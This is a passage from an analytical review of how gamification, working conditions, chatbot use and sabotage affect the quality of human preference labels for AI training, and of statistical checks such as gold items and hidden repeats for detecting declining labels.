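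Other recent projects have scored people on accuracy. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used DiagnosUs, a phone app on which people label medical images and compete for small cash prizes. Players searched ultrasound clips for B-lines, bright streaks that are a sign of congestion in the lungs. The app scored players on gold items mixed in with the other clips and showed them the correct answer after each one.

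Over eight days, 426 players gave 99,238 opinions for prizes totalling $1,100. Their pooled answers matched the experts' consensus on 87.9% of 198 test clips. The average expert matched it on 85.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each expert had helped set that consensus, which inflated the experts' scores. When the researchers compared each expert with the consensus of the other five, the crowd scored 87.4% and the experts 80.8%.

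In a companion study, *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (Jin, Duggan and colleagues, 2023), 214 players drew the B-lines on still images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' consensus, the players' combined drawings scored 0.755 and individual experts' drawings scored 0.643.

These labels are good, but the game features may explain only a little of their quality. Duggan and colleagues ignored opinions from anyone whose recent accuracy was below 80%. This left about a third of the opinions, from 114 players, more than half of whom had some medical experience. Jin and colleagues used only 1,000 of the 13,939 drawings of their test images. Both teams then compared pooled answers with single experts, and pooling alone tends to raise accuracy. Neither team had a group that labelled the same images without prizes or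 a leaderboard. Several of the researchers also work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The contests clearly attracted so many players that the researchers could discard most of the work.

*GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024) collected preference labels through *Armchair Commander*, a mobile strategy game whose players can normally earn in-game currency by watching advertisements. Zhou let 188 players earn it instead by choosing which of two AI-generated images better matched a written prompt. Some pairs were gold items, in which one image came from an entirely different prompt. Players earned currency according to their accuracy on these items, and the system removed those who did badly. In three weeks the project collected almost 10,000 labels, at a cost of about $8 in lost advertising revenue.

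The average player got 74% of the gold items right. Because the system removed weak players early, the average label came from someone with 83% accuracy, which is still low for such easy items. If players were always right when they read the prompt and guessed when they didn't, they guessed about 34% of the time, since half of all guesses are right. Zhou suspects that many players didn't read the prompts closely, and proposes a timer to slow them down.

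Zhou also tried letting players declare a tie, but removed the option because some chose it by default even when one image was clearly better. Without that option, players who can't decide have to guess, and their guesses look like considered answers. Snapshot Serengeti has the same problem because it lacks an "I don't know" button.

A score based on accuracy can still encourage people to rush if it also grows with volume. Suppose a careful rater answers 10 gold items in a week and gets 9 right, while a hasty one answers 30 and gets 18 right. With one point per correct answer, the hasty rater wins 18 to 9. If each mistake also subtracts a point, the careful rater wins 8 to 6. Ranking people by average accuracy gives the careful rater a much wider lead, 90% to 60%. Jin and colleagues' contest ranked people in roughly this way, with a minimum of 75 images to qualify for a prize.

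### Badges and streaks

Badges usually reward people for reaching a target, so they can affect when people work as well as how much. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users earn badges for activities such as voting on posts. Anderson and colleagues (2013) found that activity rose as users approached a badge and fell once they had it, a pattern known as steering. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes a similar rise before users earned a badge for 600 votes and a sharp fall afterwards.

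Part of such a peak can be a statistical illusion. A user with no interest in badges might cast one vote on nine days out of ten and 41 votes on the tenth. Of every 50 votes, 41 fall on a busy day, so the user's 600th vote probably will too. A chart that lines up many such users by the day of their 600th vote will show an average of about 34 votes on that day, although they average only 5 a day overall.

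To check for this, *One Size Does Not Fit All* also lined users up by their 500th vote, which earns no badge. The curve looked different, which suggests that the badge explains at least part of the peak. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) modeled each user's normal activity and estimated that about 20% of users sharply increased their activity before earning a badge, but at least 40% of highly active users showed no sign of changing their behavior to earn one. A badge for 1,000 comparisons could therefore have little effect on most raters but lead a minority to rush through the last fifty.

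Streaks put more pressure on people, because missing one day resets the count to zero. GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, used to show each user's current and longest streaks of daily contributions. It removed both counters without warning in May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) treats the removal as a natural experiment and compares the behaviour of 433,138 developers before and after it.

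Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least two weeks, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017. Other things, such as the developers' enthusiasm, may also have changed over that year. The timing is stronger evidence, because one of the largest drops in three years came right after the counters disappeared.

The counters also seem to have encouraged token contributions. During streaks of 60 days or more, developers made just one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. These days were most common near the end of a streak, where they made up more than 40% of days before the change. The share of work done at weekends also fell slightly, from 21.88% to 21.79%. Moldon and colleagues suspect that contributions made to save a streak weren't very productive, but they didn't measure the quality of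 the code.

Some developers had publicly committed to coding for 100 days in a row. Many of them gave up when the streak counters disappeared, and many of those who reached 100 days stopped before day 105. People motivated by a target can lose interest when they reach it or when the feature that tracks it is removed. A daily streak also gives raters a reason to log in when they are tired and do just enough to keep the count going.

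### Ranks and the people below the top

Old Weather, a Zooniverse project, asks volunteers to transcribe weather records from ships' logbooks. The volunteer who classifies the most pages on a ship becomes its captain (Zooniverse, 2013). Eveleigh and colleagues (2013) studied the volunteers' reactions and found that this competition motivated some people and put others off.

A newcomer who can finish 20 pages in an evening might lose heart if the captain has already finished 2,000. Catching up would take 100 evenings, or longer if the captain keeps working. Leaderboards that reset daily or weekly give newcomers a better chance, but each reset also gives everyone a new reason to rush.

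The most committed volunteers may not need a rank. The University of Sheffield's *Old Weather* draws on interviews with two core contributors, who described the work as a productive and interesting way to spend their free time. One did it in the evenings while listening to the radio.

Foldit and Eyewire are much closer to ordinary games. Foldit players fold proteins into stable shapes, and Eyewire players trace brain cells through microscope images. Interviews with eight volunteers suggest that people joined such projects because they were interested in science, and that the game features helped keep them involved.

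Players may also cheat when the task is only a way to advance in the game. One comparison looked at two games built around the same classification task. Some players cheated in the fantasy game, where classifying items was just a way to advance, but the accuracy of the two games' data didn't differ significantly.

### How a points system changed the questions

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) describes a game for collecting yes/no questions that AI models get wrong. The game suggests a topic and a linking phrase, and the player writes a question or statement, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". An AI model answers, and the player marks the answer right or wrong. Other players then check the question.

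| Event | Points for the player |
|---|---|
| The model answers wrongly | 5 |
| It answers wrongly and the question uses the suggested topic | 4 more |
| It answers wrongly and the question uses the suggested phrase | 4 more |
| The model answers correctly | 3 |
| The final answer after checking differs from the player's | −2 |
| The project discards the question | −3 |

Players could also earn 2 points for each question they checked, but they lost a point if they failed one of the gold items hidden among the checks. The players were Mechanical Turk workers who received $4.40 for every 300 points, so the game was also piecework. A question that earned the full 13 points was worth about 19 cents.

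The scoring rules may have rewarded false reports. A player who falsely marked the model wrong would collect 13 points and later lose 2 when the checkers disagreed, leaving 11, compared with 3 for an honest report. The paper doesn't make clear whether the game also took back the original 13 points. As another safeguard, Talmor and colleagues kept questions only from workers who did well on the gold items and had few questions discarded. They also removed 421 questions that closely matched text on the web, in case players had copied obscure facts.

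Small changes to the feedback players received seem to have affected what they wrote. When the game started showing players how often they beat the model, their average success rate rose from 26.8% over the previous ten days to 35% over the next ten. Later, the game started notifying players about rejected questions and deducting points for them. The share of questions on which checkers agreed with the player's answer then rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions also became easier. A strong model's accuracy on them rose from 66% to almost 70%, apparently because players were avoiding hard questions that checkers might reject. Neither change had a control group, and the researchers periodically retrained the opposing model, which changed what players had to do to beat it.

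The work was as concentrated in a few people as it is in volunteer projects. 55 of the 2,537 players wrote more than 85% of the final questions. The researchers kept only about one in ten of the questions that players wrote (14,343 of 144,682). Each question in the dataset still cost only 17 cents, about half as much as in the previous version.

### Volunteers who built AI datasets

OpenAssistant tried to create an open alternative to ChatGPT using RLHF data from volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies, ranked the replies and gave 461,292 quality ratings. They earned points and levels, and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

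Many of the points came later and depended on other volunteers. A reply earned more if others ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints and negative labels, so they knew whose work to check first.

Points from peers discourage spam, but they also reward people for writing what the other volunteers like. Those volunteers were not typical of the public. Among the 270 who answered a survey, 89% were men and the median age was 26. A few power users also supplied a large share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values and interests.

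Points didn't balance the workload either. Contributors earned more for replying as the assistant than for writing an opening prompt, but they wrote so many prompts that the project had to choose among them by lottery. In the released data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were a single unanswered prompt.

OpenAssistant began in January 2023, and Kilcher announced in October that it was shutting down. Willison writes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team declared the project a success because other developers were using its data, but could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and moderation. Even with leaderboards, people still had to check the labels that unpaid contributors produced. LAION, the organisation behind the project, has published a final version of the dataset.

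*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that changed its scoring partway through. Volunteers around the world wrote and edited example questions and answers in 65 languages. At first, they earned points only for quantity. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions also received certificates and project clothing. The project needed prompts phrased as questions or instructions, but one person made 3,684 contributions without phrasing the prompts that way.

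Halfway through, the team introduced a score that included other volunteers' ratings:

score = (average rating of edits − 3, or 0 if negative) × number of edits + share of new examples with positive feedback × number of new examples

Reviewers rated edits from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no noticeable improvement, so pointless edits earned nothing. But volume could make up for lower quality, since 200 edits with an average rating of 3.5 earned as much as 100 edits with an average of 4.

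After the change, volunteers contributed more and wrote longer answers. The added length may be an improvement, because the guidelines had asked volunteers to expand very short answers. But reviewers also tended to approve of longer examples (the correlation was 0.27), so volunteers may have learned that longer answers were rewarded. Singh and colleagues didn't measure accuracy before and after, and other things may have changed at the same time.

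The game features didn't keep most people involved for long. The average volunteer contributed on five days, and activity was usually highest just after someone joined.

### Can games supply both quality and quantity?

Santy and colleagues argue that games could provide both more and better data, because people play by choice but within rules that a developer sets. However, they know of no sustained effort to collect machine learning data through games. They attribute this partly to researchers' inexperience in designing enjoyable games and partly to the difficulty of keeping players' trust.

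Their examples are weaker support than they appear. They cite *CommonsenseQA 2.0* as a case where game features improved participation and quality, but its players were earning money. They also cite Zooniverse and Foldit as lasting projects. Zooniverse has lasted, but most of its projects are plain classification tasks, and most volunteers never return for a second day.

In Foldit, which is a real game, software can calculate how stable a folded protein is likely to be, so players can try any shape and usually tell from the score whether they have improved it. In preference rating, no software can independently score a judgment about which of two answers is better, and the developer wouldn't need the rater if it could.

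The argument is stronger for data that records how people behave. Santy and colleagues mention *Minecraft*, a building game in which researchers have collected conversations between players working towards a shared goal. The players' natural conversation was the data, so nobody had to make careful judgments about it. Preference rating often requires people to read and check two long answers, and it's difficult to make that fun without giving players a reason to skip the checking.

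### Features that suit preference labels

Preferences have no answer key, so any score has to measure something else, such as volume, regular attendance, agreement with other raters or accuracy on gold items. One way to judge a feature's risk is to ask how a rater could do well on it with the least effort.

| Feature | Easiest way to do well | Likely risk to preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard for the number of labels | Read less of each answer | High |
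| Daily streak | Make a few quick choices when tired | High |
| Leaderboard for agreement | Choose whatever most people would choose | High |
| Badge for a total number of labels | Rush as the target approaches | Moderate |
| Private feedback on gold items | Learn to recognise the gold items | Fairly low |
| Shared display of the group's progress | No personal score to raise | Low |

These ratings are judgments, because none of the studies compared the features on preference labels. A shared progress display probably carries the least risk, as long as it doesn't name individuals or show who is fastest. It may also do little good, since the evidence from the Mount Fuji sessions is so weak.

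Private feedback on gold items is more promising because it can teach raters. Players in Jin and colleagues' contest became more accurate as they labelled more images and saw the correct answers, and eventually came close to matching individual experts. Some of that improvement may have come from weaker players dropping out. Like gold items in general, this feedback suits questions of fact better than questions of taste.

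Santy and colleagues suggest recognising people after they have contributed, without promising a reward in advance. A surprise thank-you gives raters no reason to rush, but they will soon come to expect it. If a vendor thanks its fastest raters every month, for example, the others will work out that it is rewarding speed.

Contractors may not feel free to ignore a leaderboard, as with a vendor's messages. To keep a feature a game, a vendor would have to separate it from pay and work assignments and let raters turn it off.

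## Surveys, interviews and press reports from people who rate AI output

AI companies rarely describe the working conditions that determine whether a contractor can ignore a leaderboard, take a break or spend longer on a hard comparison. Most public information about those conditions comes from the raters, through surveys and interviews with reporters. Their accounts are good evidence of what can go wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often it does or how it affects the labels.

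### Surveys of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives figures for the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025), a branch of the Communications Workers of America, released it with TechEquity, an advocacy group, on 30 September 2025. Between April and July that year, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members first, then shared the survey through social media and worker networks.

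TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* was open to anyone who had worked with data for AI systems in the United States within the past six months. That included content moderators, so the figures don't describe preference raters alone. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

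The survey covered working conditions but didn't examine any labels, so the table lists each condition with the closest measurement from the research described earlier.

| Condition | What raters report | Closest measurement of an effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | More than half of those with a target time say it is often too short for accurate work | Paid planet hunters who worked fastest missed the most dips |
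| Poor training | 87% regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for | None known |
| Waiting for work | 66% wait at least three hours a week, and 26% more than eight | Bing raters' scores varied with the hour, but nobody has measured the effect of waiting |
| Sudden closures | Individual accounts | None known |
| Distressing content | Individual accounts | None known |
| Prospect of replacement | 36% believe they are training AI to do their own job | None known |

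The 160 people were not a random sample. Even if they had been, most of these percentages would only be accurate to within about 8 points, and the actual error could be much larger. People with grievances, or with friends in the union, were probably more likely to see the survey and answer it. But the six-month rule excluded people who had left the industry earlier, some of whom may have been the unhappiest.

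Respondents also liked working from home, setting their own schedules and taking breaks when they needed to. A rater who can stop when tired has some of the protection that volunteers have, but loses pay by stopping. However, 55% had at least one other job, and for people with several data employers, the survey covered only the main one. A rater who seems rested in a vendor's records, having just started work, could therefore have already worked a full day elsewhere.

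Academic surveys are not backed by unions. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes one by Ter Hoeven and her team, who posted a short questionnaire as a paid task on platforms in Europe and got more than 5,000 responses. Many of the workers were highly educated, and they often had trouble entering the ordinary labour market, for example because they were migrants or cared for relatives. This method reaches people through the platforms where they work, but it misses anyone who ignores small tasks or has already left.

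Conditions also differ too much between markets for one survey to represent them all. A UCLA Anderson Review article on a survey of more than 900 Mechanical Turk workers cites an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour there, about an eighth of the American respondents' figure.

### Target times and missing feedback

A target time can change a verdict even if the rater is trying hard. In an invented example, Marta compares two answers, and the better-written one makes four claims she could look up, one of which is false. Reading takes her two minutes and each look-up takes another two, so she can check all four claims in ten minutes, two in six minutes and only one in four minutes. She chooses the correct answer whenever she finds the error, but when she misses it she chooses the better-written answer 80% of the time. The correct answer then wins every comparison at ten minutes, 60% at six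 and 40% at four, so cutting the target from six minutes to four reverses the majority.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 article in The Verge. Nearly all said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay fell. A retail expert hired through Mercor saw the time target for one kind of task drop from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

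Some raters respond by hiding how long they take. A television producer told Dzieza that colleagues who admitted to running over the target were gone from the project by the next day. He began switching off Mercor's time-tracking software while he read instructions, and when he reached the target he stopped the clock and kept working for free. This may have protected the quality of his work, but the records understated his hours. If many raters do the same, the vendor will see people finishing on time and may decide it can cut the target again. Analysts who use logged hours to look for fatigue will also underestimate how long people have been working.

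Managers sometimes gave little help with unclear criteria. The same producer said that when he asked for guidance, he got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use his judgment. Another worker lost access to Data Annotation Tech, a platform run by the vendor Surge AI. His task list was suddenly empty and the support button no longer worked. He wondered whether the quality of his work had slipped, but nobody told him. A dismissal like this might remove a poor rater, but the rater learns nothing from it, and colleagues can only guess which of their habits could get them dismissed.

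Vendors can also leave part of the work unpaid. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a commentary on the industry, describes mathematicians who earn $50 an hour for writing questions that a model can't answer. If the model quickly gets a question right, the writer earns nothing for it. Someone who fails half the time averages $25 an hour, and has a reason to try obscure facts or ambiguous wording instead of useful tests of reasoning. Other mathematicians must approve each question, which should catch some of the bad ones, but reviewing pays half as much as writing.

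### Waiting, then rushing

Only 30% of the American respondents said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who earns the median $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour overall. That person has good reason to take as many tasks as possible when they arrive.

A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya said that on her second Mercor project, managers announced new tasks in a chat channel and people would "jump on them like piranhas", working as fast as they could while a bar showed how many tasks remained. She left meals to join in. Another worker heard at 7 p.m. that tasks were available and tried to work as many hours as she could before bed.

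A shared queue also gives the fastest people the most influence over the data. Suppose ten careful raters need six minutes per comparison and ten hasty ones need two. In an hour, the careful group finishes 100 comparisons and the hasty group finishes 300, so three quarters of the labels come from half the raters. Giving everyone the same number of comparisons would reduce the hasty group's share to half. None of the published accounts includes records that would show how large this effect is on a real project.

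### Attrition decided by employers and clients

Katya had enjoyed her first project, which involved writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists. Mercor paused it two days after she started. A few days later, a supervisor told the group it was over. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment.

Larger closures follow the same pattern. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor abruptly ended Musen, a labelling project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Workers had expected it to continue until at least 2026. Mercor then offered them a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. A graphic designer who moved to Nova told Dzieza that it was the same job without team leads or help channels, and that people couldn't tell whether they had to repeat their earlier assessments.

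Asked about such complaints, Mercor's spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job.

The vendor may not have much warning either. People in the industry described a cycle to Dzieza in which an AI developer finds a weakness in its model, buys a batch of data, then pauses the work to see whether the data helped. The developer may then change its request, choose another vendor or stop. Clients can also leave for reasons unrelated to the raters. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) links OpenAI's decision to phase out its work with Scale to Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the company, which had raised concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' plans. Google reportedly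 planned to leave too. Vendors can also close. Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reports the liquidation of Sama, a labelling company.

If volunteers leave when they get tired, their departure keeps some poor labels out of the data. Project closures, dismissals and pay cuts affect the data differently. A closure removes careful and careless raters alike, while dismissing people for slowness may remove the careful ones first. A pay cut removes people who have better options, who may or may not be the better raters.

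Closures also make rater drift hard to detect. When work resumes after a pause, the raters, the guidelines and the model that writes the answers may all have changed at once. Analysts normally separate drift from turnover by tracking the raters who stayed, but after a closure there may be none.

The survey found a median tenure of one year with the current employer. That employer may have moved a rater between many projects, and most respondents were presumably still in their jobs, so the figure doesn't show how long raters last on a project.

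### Distressing content

Some raters work with material that would upset most people. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) gives the example of people who sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Only 23% of the American respondents had health insurance from their employer, so many may have had trouble getting help.

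Preference raters also see users' private distress. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each one, a contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques several possible replies. Contractors have written instructions to report conversations that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a privacy filter, but it acknowledges in its description of the filter that it can miss details. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

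Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that distress shifts preferences remains untested. Distress may also affect who does the rating. Contractors on the project choose tasks from a dashboard, and if they can recognise upsetting ones in advance, sensitive people may avoid them. Labels on the most upsetting conversations would then come mostly from raters who are less easily upset, or who need the money more. A developer could check for this by comparing who rates these conversations with who rates ordinary ones.

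### Training a replacement

Of the American respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. A WIRED investigation, summarised by Slashdot, found internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic's raters were training a system to rate Google's AI responses automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters. Two workers also filed a complaint with the US labour board, alleging that GlobalLogic had fired them unfairly after they raised concerns about pay transparency or spoke up for colleagues.

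Resentful raters don't necessarily produce bad labels. Katya blamed ChatGPT for ending her old career and found the idea of training a model depressing, but she enjoyed her first project in the two days before Mercor paused it.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor who had rated outputs for several AI companies and admitted to sabotaging the ratings by either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

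That doubt is reasonable if such behaviour is rare. Suppose honest raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time. If a tenth of the pool clicks at random, the correct answer wins 68% of comparisons. If that tenth instead reverses its honest verdicts, the correct answer wins 66%, because each saboteur cancels out an honest rater while a random clicker only dilutes the result. But where a project collects one label per comparison, no other rater can outvote a saboteur. It is also impossible to tell from a single anonymous admission how many saboteurs there are.

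### Raters who use chatbots

Early measurements of how much workers use AI to do their tasks came from crowdsourcing. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* reports a 2023 estimate that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work in one test. The range is now mainly of historical interest because the workers were writing summaries with 2023 chatbots. There seems to be no comparable published estimate for contractors who choose between answers.

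Cox's September 2026 report on dismissed contractors shows that some of OpenAI's raters also use AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than 10,000 contractors according to an internal document. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One claimed that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". In a group of 5,000, that could mean 100 people (2%) or 1,000 (20%). Neither figure would include people who avoided detection.

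One contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had turned to AI for "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job or sense of contributing to society. This fits the idea that people take shortcuts when work loses its meaning, but the motive could also have been financial. The retail expert in Dzieza's article was supposed to write requests that would make a model fail. After her target time fell, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to do it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded artificial and, if so, to make it sound more human.

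#### High agreement with little human judgment

Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same answer, which makes their labels look reliable. Suppose that careful raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time on every pair. A chatbot chooses correctly on 70% of pairs and always repeats its verdict when someone asks again. If a share u of raters copies it, two randomly chosen raters agree this often:

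agreement = 58% + 42% × u²

The first term is the agreement between careful raters, and the second is the extra agreement when both people copy the same verdict. If each answer is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa rises as follows:

| Share of raters who copy the chatbot | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 25% | 61% | 0.21 |
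| 50% | 69% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 82% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The correct answer wins 70% of all comparisons in every row, so an overall average wouldn't reveal the change either. But when half the raters copy the chatbot, the correct answer wins 85% of votes on pairs that the chatbot judges correctly and only 35% on the others. The majority is then wrong on three pairs in ten.

Real chatbots vary their answers, and raters may use different ones, so agreement would rise less than it does here. But chatbot use also affects other checks. A chatbot's answers don't get worse over a shift, so labels from a rater who uses one may look unusually steady. If the chatbot's maker updates it, many raters' labels could change on the same day even though the raters haven't changed. And if raters consult a chatbot made by the developer they work for, that developer's next model may learn the old model's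 preferences from data labeled as human feedback.

#### Detection and dismissal

Companies rely heavily on rules and human reviewers to catch raters who use AI. According to documents that Cox obtained, reviewers are told not to use AI for their own comments and not to use AI detectors, which are described there as unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. They must judge the overall pattern, and they may not tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

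These clues work best on written critiques. A choice between two answers contains no words or punctuation to examine, and a fast click could come from someone using a chatbot or someone who didn't read the answers. Asking raters to explain their choices gives reviewers more to examine, but raters can also use a chatbot to write the explanation.

Even fairly good reviewers could dismiss many innocent people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers correctly identify 80 of them. If they also wrongly accuse 5% of the 900 honest raters, then 45 of the 125 people they accuse, or 36%, are innocent. Keeping the reasons secret makes AI use harder to disguise, but innocent raters then have more trouble defending themselves. Neither the documents nor the contractors' accounts include an error rate.

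Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. When it confirms that an expert has used AI for a task, it immediately removes that person from the project. Data companies also say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. One weakness of this approach is that workers can switch the software off, as the two workers in Dzieza's article did, one to work longer and the other to get help from a chatbot.

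### What outsiders can't verify

Most of the press accounts come from a few people who chose to talk. Cox's articles invite raters to get in touch, which is a sensible way to find sources but tends to attract people with something to report. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation based on 10 current and former employees of one contractor, while Google alone relies on thousands of raters. Documents such as internal guides can show that a company bans chatbots, but not how many raters obey the ban.

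Confidentiality agreements limit the evidence further. Many raters speak under false names because they fear losing work, and vendors often don't tell them which company will use their labels. Readers can't check whether two anonymous complaints concern the same project, and raters may not know whether the developer trained on their labels or threw them away.

The organisations involved have interests too. According to the survey form, one purpose of the research is to help organisations "working to build worker power". This may have influenced who took part and which questions they answered, though it doesn't make the answers false. Vendors sell verified human expertise, so they have an interest in presenting AI use as rare and under control.

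The survey researchers and reporters didn't have access to the labels, so their findings can't show whether worse conditions led to worse data. Vendors and developers could check this with records they probably already have. When Musen became Nova, for instance, some people continued similar work for 24% less money. Comparing these workers' accuracy on the same gold items before and after the switch would show whether it fell, but not whether the pay cut or the loss of team leads was responsible.

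## Tests of methods that detect or correct declining labels

Comparing raters' accuracy on the same gold items before and after a change works only if each rater has answered enough of those items. Mercor could make this comparison for the workers who moved from Musen to Nova. Gold items are one of five common checks, each of which misses some problems.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
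|---|---|---|
| Gold items | A fall in accuracy, even one that all raters share | Changes in taste, or carelessness among raters who recognise the gold items |
| Hidden repeats | One rater's inconsistency or changed standards | A mistake that the rater makes every time |
| Items shared between batches | A change in the pool's verdicts | Whether the old or the new verdicts are better |
| Agreement per batch | Labels becoming more scattered | A shift that all raters share |
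| Response times | Choices too fast for anyone to have read the answers | Slow inattention |

### How many gold items are enough

A rater's score on gold items varies by luck. The usual size of that variation is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the rater's true accuracy and n is the number of gold items. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 6.7 points on 20 items and 3 points on 100. If accuracy falls to 80%, the expected score on 20 items drops from 18 to 16, and a steady rater could easily get 16 through bad luck. On 100 items it drops from 90 to 80, more than three standard errors.

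The table shows what happens if the developer sets an alarm roughly halfway between the two expected scores.

| | 20 gold items | 100 gold items |
|---|---|---|
| Score that sets off the alarm | 16 or fewer | 85 or fewer |
| Steady raters (90%) who set it off | 13% | 7% |
| Declining raters (80%) who don't | 41% | 8% |

These figures apply if the developer already knows that the rater used to be right 90% of the time. If the 90% also comes from 100 gold items, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a 10-point fall is only just detectable.

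Collecting 100 gold answers from one rater also takes longer than many projects last. If a rater finishes 34 long comparisons in a four-hour shift and one in 20 is a gold item, reaching 100 takes 59 shifts, or nearly twelve working weeks.

Pooling raters is much faster. Fifty such raters produce about 425 gold answers a week, or 106 for each hour of the shift. That is just enough to detect a 10-point fall in accuracy between the first hour and the fourth, though detecting a 3-point fall would take about two months. The pooled average would still hide a few people whose accuracy falls sharply. Mou and colleagues identified nine such image sorters, who passed their attention checks but became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of the session.

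### Repeats, shared items, agreement and speed

Hidden repeats need no answer key, so they also work for questions of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They recommend showing each repeat after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

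If a rater is right with probability q and makes mistakes at random, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

A rater who makes random errors when choosing between two answers will make the same choice on a repeated item 82% of the time if they are 90% accurate, and 68% of the time if they are 80% accurate. Twenty repeats are therefore about as good as twenty gold items at detecting a rise in random errors. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat their earlier choice every time, however often the longer answer is wrong.

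A developer can detect changes in the rater pool by repeating items across batches, even when different people label each batch. Suppose the same 50 pairs appear in the March and June batches, with five votes on each pair per batch. Raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time in March and 65% in June. With 250 votes per batch, the 10-point difference is 2.3 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. A newer model can't have caused it, because the answers are identical. The developer still has to look at raters who worked on both batches to find out whether people changed their minds or new people joined. Microsoft did something similar when it collected fresh labels to trace Bing's overnight drop.

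Agreement compares raters only with one another, so it can rise as labels get worse. If 70% of raters first choose the correct, shorter answer, but everyone then starts judging by length and 90% choose the wrong, longer one, agreement rises from 58% to 82%. Falling agreement is more informative, as in the Setswana project, but harder items can also cause it.

Checking response times takes the least effort of any method, but the results are the easiest to misread. Nobody can read two long answers in ten seconds, so a minimum time catches the worst cases. Above that minimum, a rater who speeds up may have learned the guidelines or may have stopped looking things up.

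### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer who finds an inconsistent rater must decide what to do with that person's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this using two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

The researchers propose four tests of consistency. A rater should give the same item a similar score on another occasion, give similar scores to two wordings of the same request, and make the same choice when two answers swap places. The rater's positions should also be consistent across different items that involve the same value, such as privacy. None of these tests can detect when raters understand a criterion differently but each apply it consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both will pass.

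The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion to report. Each classification is a judgment, because a rater who has an opinion but isn't paying attention can produce the same scores.

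PluriHarms compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen differences that the researcher didn't.

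To study the effect of removing raters, the team used another measure:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one harm theme / variance expected in a random sample of that rater's scores

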